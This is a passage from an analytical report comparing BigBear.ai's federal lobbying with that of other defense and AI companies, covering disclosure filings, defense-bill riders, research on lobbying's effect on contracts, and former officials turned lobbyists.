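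| 2025 budget law, defense money | Simulation software for shipyards | The law has $450 million for AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding | BigBear.ai sought or received any of it |

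## How BigBear.ai compares with other sellers of military and security AI

BigBear.ai spends far less on lobbying than the best-known AI companies, but perhaps more than some of them as a share of revenue.

### Spending

Palantir, which sells data analysis software to many of the same agencies, spent more than $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from roughly $2 million in 2020. It has hired over 50 lobbyists, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and OpenAI nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). BigBear.ai's three known lobbying fees for 2025 total $150,000. Even if the missing reports raised that to $560,000, Palantir would still have spent more than ten times as much.

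In the last quarter of 2025, Venture Government Strategies reported receiving $80,000 from BigBear.ai, and Palantir reported spending $1.61 million on lobbying, according to Legis1, a service that summarizes lobbying filings. CHAOS Industries, a defense startup that had just begun lobbying with its own staff, spent $100,000.

Relative to revenue, BigBear.ai probably spends more on lobbying than Palantir does. Palantir (2025) reported $1.23 million in lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2025. *Palantir shares slide despite strong AI-driven revenue growth* (Mohanty and Panda, 2025) gives its revenue that quarter as $1.2 billion, so lobbying took about 0.10% of it. BigBear.ai's minimum for the whole of 2025 is 0.12%, and Venture's fee alone was about 0.25% of an average quarter's revenue. But Palantir also has many commercial customers, so its lobbying would be a larger share of its government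 sales alone.

Lobbying spending rose across the industry in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic spent 26% more in the second quarter than in the first, and OpenAI almost 18% more. Three other companies in the table below differ more from BigBear.ai in what they sell. Anduril makes drones and surveillance towers (Anduril, 2026), and General Atomics is an older contractor best known for the Predator and Reaper drones (General Atomics, 2026). IDEMIA is a French biometrics company whose US identity business is represented by the lobbying firm BGR Government Affairs (BGR Government Affairs, 2026).

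| Company | Latest quarter with a known figure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Atomics | Q1 2026 | $2.27 million | General Atomics |
| Palantir | Q2 2026 | $2.08 million | Legis1 |
| Anthropic | Q2 2026 | $1.97 million | Stan |
| OpenAI | Q2 2026 | $1.2 million | Stan |
| Anduril | Q2 2026 | $460,000 | Anduril |
| Shield AI (military drones) | Q2 2026 | $350,000 | Legis1 |
| CHAOS Industries | Q2 2026 | $220,000 | Legis1 |
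| BigBear.ai, through Venture only | Q4 2025 | $80,000 | Venture Government Strategies (2026) |
| IDEMIA, through BGR only | Q2 2026 | $50,000 | BGR Government Affairs |

The figures for BigBear.ai and IDEMIA each cover one outside firm, so either company's total may be higher. General Atomics' figure includes lobbying on nuclear fusion, reactors and satellites, which has little to do with military AI. Anduril's figure should already include what it paid outside firms. One of them, Cornerstone Government Affairs (2026), reported $60,000 from Anduril for the first quarter of 2026.

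*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have counted outside firms' fees twice. Its $7.5 million shouldn't be compared with the quarterly figures in the table.

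### What the reports name

Palantir's report for the third quarter of 2025 and Venture's for the fourth cite almost the same laws, including the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the Defense appropriations bill and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Venture adds only its general phrase about AI policy and the Homeland Security bill. Palantir lists the same four subjects for each measure under its defense code: Army intelligence and readiness programs, "battlefield domain awareness", command and control in space, and Air Force data analytics. These subjects narrow a bill of thousands of lines to a few programs, though they don't identify line items or section numbers.

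General Atomics goes further and repeats each bill for every product line it concerns, such as drones or the sensors they carry. Anduril names one program, CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers along the border. It also lists "acquisition policy" at the Department of Defense, so its lobbying extends to how the Pentagon buys. BGR lists no bills for IDEMIA but includes subjects that Venture leaves out, such as aviation security, identity verification and "contactless capture biometrics". None of these companies says which section of a bill it wants changed, or how.

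Venture's vagueness may reflect how outside firms report more than anything specific to BigBear.ai. Cornerstone lists only whole bills for Anduril, even though Anduril's own report is among the most detailed. A company's staff know which program pays for which product, while an outside firm can meet the form's requirements with a few bill numbers. BigBear.ai appears to have no lobbyists of its own, so there is no detailed in-house report to supply what Venture omits.

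Venture discloses more contacts with agencies than Palantir does. Palantir's report lists only the House and Senate, despite the company's interest in Army programs, while Venture's also lists the Army and three other executive offices. BGR's report lists ten executive offices, including the White House, CBP and the Transportation Security Administration, but no contact with Congress. Because BGR's report uses only the science and technology code, a search by code for homeland security lobbying would miss it.

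### Where interests meet and conflict

Most of these companies would gain if the Pentagon bought commercial software faster and with fewer accounting rules. Palantir won a lawsuit in 2016 that forced the Army to consider commercial products before paying for a custom system. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Congress they had lobbied on defense procurement, according to Stan. BigBear.ai can benefit from this lobbying without paying for it, which is one reason its small lobbying fees may understate the lobbying done in its favor.

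The companies compete over who gets the money. Palantir's "Army intelligence and readiness programs" overlap with BigBear.ai's main Army project, which replaces 15 older systems that track the Army's forces. At the border, Anduril's towers and BigBear.ai's face recognition could compete for the same $6.168 billion that Congress gave CBP. IDEMIA is a more direct rival because it also sells biometrics to the agencies that screen travelers.

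OpenAI and Anthropic can be both suppliers and competitors to a platform like Ask Sage, which needs models from such companies but loses business when they sell directly to an agency. If the Pentagon bought ChatGPT directly more often, that would help OpenAI and hurt BigBear.ai, even if both companies had lobbied for faster purchases of commercial AI.

### AI riders on the fiscal 2026 defense act

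Some AI sections of the fiscal 2026 NDAA came from the armed services committees' own drafts. Members of Congress wanted to attach other proposals that had less to do with defense because both parties expected the act to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) describes major fights over AI policy in early December 2025. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the act "the last train leaving the station".

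The timing matters because committee leaders negotiate the final text largely in private. They can drop a provision that one chamber has passed or add one that neither has, and each chamber then votes on the whole package. A lobbyist who wants a rider added or removed must therefore persuade a few negotiators.

Congress left the two proposals that drew the most attention out of the final NDAA. One would have blocked many state AI laws. House leaders and the White House tried to add it to the NDAA after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strip a similar measure from the budget law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among its supporters, and dozens of state attorneys general opposed it. The other, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA. Nvidia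 opposed it and Microsoft supported it.

Neither would have changed much for BigBear.ai, which doesn't export chips and sells mainly to federal agencies. There is no sign that it took a side.

### Whether lobbying wins contracts

Companies with large federal contracts often lobby heavily, but the contracts may cause the lobbying. A contractor with $500 million at stake has more reason to watch an appropriations bill than one with $5 million, and more money to pay for lobbying. Both can also have a common cause, such as the military's growing interest in AI, which would increase Palantir's sales and its lobbying budget even if the lobbying achieved nothing. Lobbying and sales also don't always move together. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, Palantir's lobbying expenses fell by a quarter while its revenue grew.

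To get around this, researchers look for events that change a company's political connections but not its products. In a 2013 study in the *Review of Finance*, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So sorted S&P 500 companies by their directors' party ties and followed their federal contracts after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. Companies with Republican-connected boards gained contracts, and those with Democratic-connected boards lost them. The companies had chosen these directors before the election, so the later contracts can't explain the connections.

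In a 2021 study in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Denes and Ran Duchin used the sudden deaths and resignations of politicians to study the effects of political connections on government contracts. They found that politically connected contractors bid low at first and then renegotiated better terms. If that pattern is common, counting only new awards leaves out some of the benefits of influence. Both studies are decent evidence that connections matter in procurement, but neither measures the return on a dollar of lobbying, and results for S&P 500 companies may not carry over to a company with revenue of $128 million.

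BigBear.ai's history shows that timing alone is poor evidence of lobbying's effects. The Army awarded the company's $165 million contract without competition in October 2024, according to Intelligence Community News' *BigBear.ai secures US Army GFIM-OE production contract*. Venture and Capital Park Partners didn't start working for the company until spring 2025. Its Army revenue then fell during 2025, while it was paying more lobbyists. Timing alone would suggest that lobbying reduced BigBear.ai's Army work, but the company more likely hired lobbyists because it was losing business or because its new chief executive wanted a bigger presence in Washington.

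The October 2026 announcement of more than $225 million in federal awards since July is no better as evidence. Prior describes the two CBP contracts among them as "recompetes", in which an agency reopens the bidding for work it already buys. BigBear.ai won both with partners, whose bids and relationships with CBP may have mattered as much as BigBear.ai's lobbying.

More than 25 other awards were for generative AI. Prior credits the company's second-quarter revenue growth to Ask Sage, which already had government customers when BigBear.ai bought it. Prior names five agencies among the buyers, but only the Coast Guard belongs to a department on Venture's contact list for late 2025. The Nickles Group, which has represented Ask Sage since 2025, may have contacted the other four.

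The rest of the announcement fits the lobbying better. It includes work for US Central Command and US Southern Command, which are part of the Department of Defense, and for classified intelligence customers. Venture had contacted both the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But almost any military contract would match a list of contacts that includes the Department of Defense. Venture's contacts were also at least six months before the awards, and no report shows what BigBear.ai's lobbyists did in 2026.

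Even the size of the awards is uncertain. BigBear.ai's backlog rose from $269.6 million to about $330 million in the third quarter, while the company earned $43.6 million in revenue. If all that revenue came out of the backlog, new work added about $104 million to it, less than half of the announced sum. The other awards may have come in early October, or the announcement may count contracts at their maximum value, which customers might never order in full.

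### Former officials and weak disclosure

Critics of defense lobbying object most to the "revolving door", through which officials leave government and then lobby their old colleagues. General Atomics employs Stephen Jones, who was a Senate liaison for the secretary of the Air Force until 2024, to lobby on defense issues. The company reports contacting the Air Force about those issues. Nora Khalil, who works on the company's energy issues, was an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration and later worked for the congressional panels that write the agency's budget. The defense software company Govini, now called Air, files under its legal name, Poplicus. Its *Lobbying Registration* lists a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for industrial policy and a lobbyist who worked in the defense secretary's office until 2025.

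BigBear.ai has similar links through McAleenan, who once ran CBP, and Venture's Kevin Yoder, who chaired the House panel that funds the agency. In August 2026 the company added Sean Gainey, a retired Army lieutenant general, to its board. Gainey co-founded the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones in 2020, according to *BigBear.ai Adds Retired Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey to Its Board* (Bennet, 2026). A 2017 law bars retired officers of that rank from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but not from joining a contractor's board.

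There is good evidence that clients pay for such connections. A 2012 study in the *American Economic Review* by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The study doesn't show that the clients got what they wanted.

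General Atomics and Cornerstone list past jobs for most of their lobbyists every quarter. Anduril's latest report lists them only for its one new lobbyist, and Venture's report for BigBear.ai lists none.

Other filings are even less informative. Legis1 found that Shield AI's report of $350,000 in spending listed no lobbying issues. When Palantir hired the firm of Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator from Alaska, the June 2026 registration gave only two broad issue codes and no specific issue, according to Legis1. Poplicus signed its registration in July 2026, but the bills it names are the defense bills for fiscal 2024.

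Lobbying totals also leave out political fundraising. Shaw (2026), in *DCCC Rakes in Millions From Palantir Lobbyists*, used election filings to trace money that Palantir's lobbyists brought to the House Democrats' campaign committee. Many of these lobbyists have other clients, so not all of the money can be attributed to Palantir. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The report argues that such spending drowns out the public and calls for stronger transparency rules. Its main concern is AI regulation, so its argument applies less directly to a small contractor that mostly wants agencies to buy its software.

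Lobbyists reply that officials need the information. Cristina Antelo, whose firm Palantir hired in early 2026, told NOTUS that she wanted to "educate and inform" members of Congress who oversee the company's work. Congress does need more information. After the military used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's Claude to help direct airstrikes in Iran, congressional defense leaders told NOTUS they still didn't clearly understand how the military was using AI in combat. But a vendor's lobbyist has little reason to volunteer its software's weaknesses, and the public can't check what the lobbyist tells Congress.

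The industry also argues that small companies have to lobby because established contractors already know the programs and the people who run them. The spending gap gives this argument some support, but hiring lobbyists doesn't necessarily put a small company on equal terms. Singularity Defense, a small contractor, paid $50,000 in one quarter to the firm of Howard McKeon, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. McKeon's other clients include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, according to Legis1.
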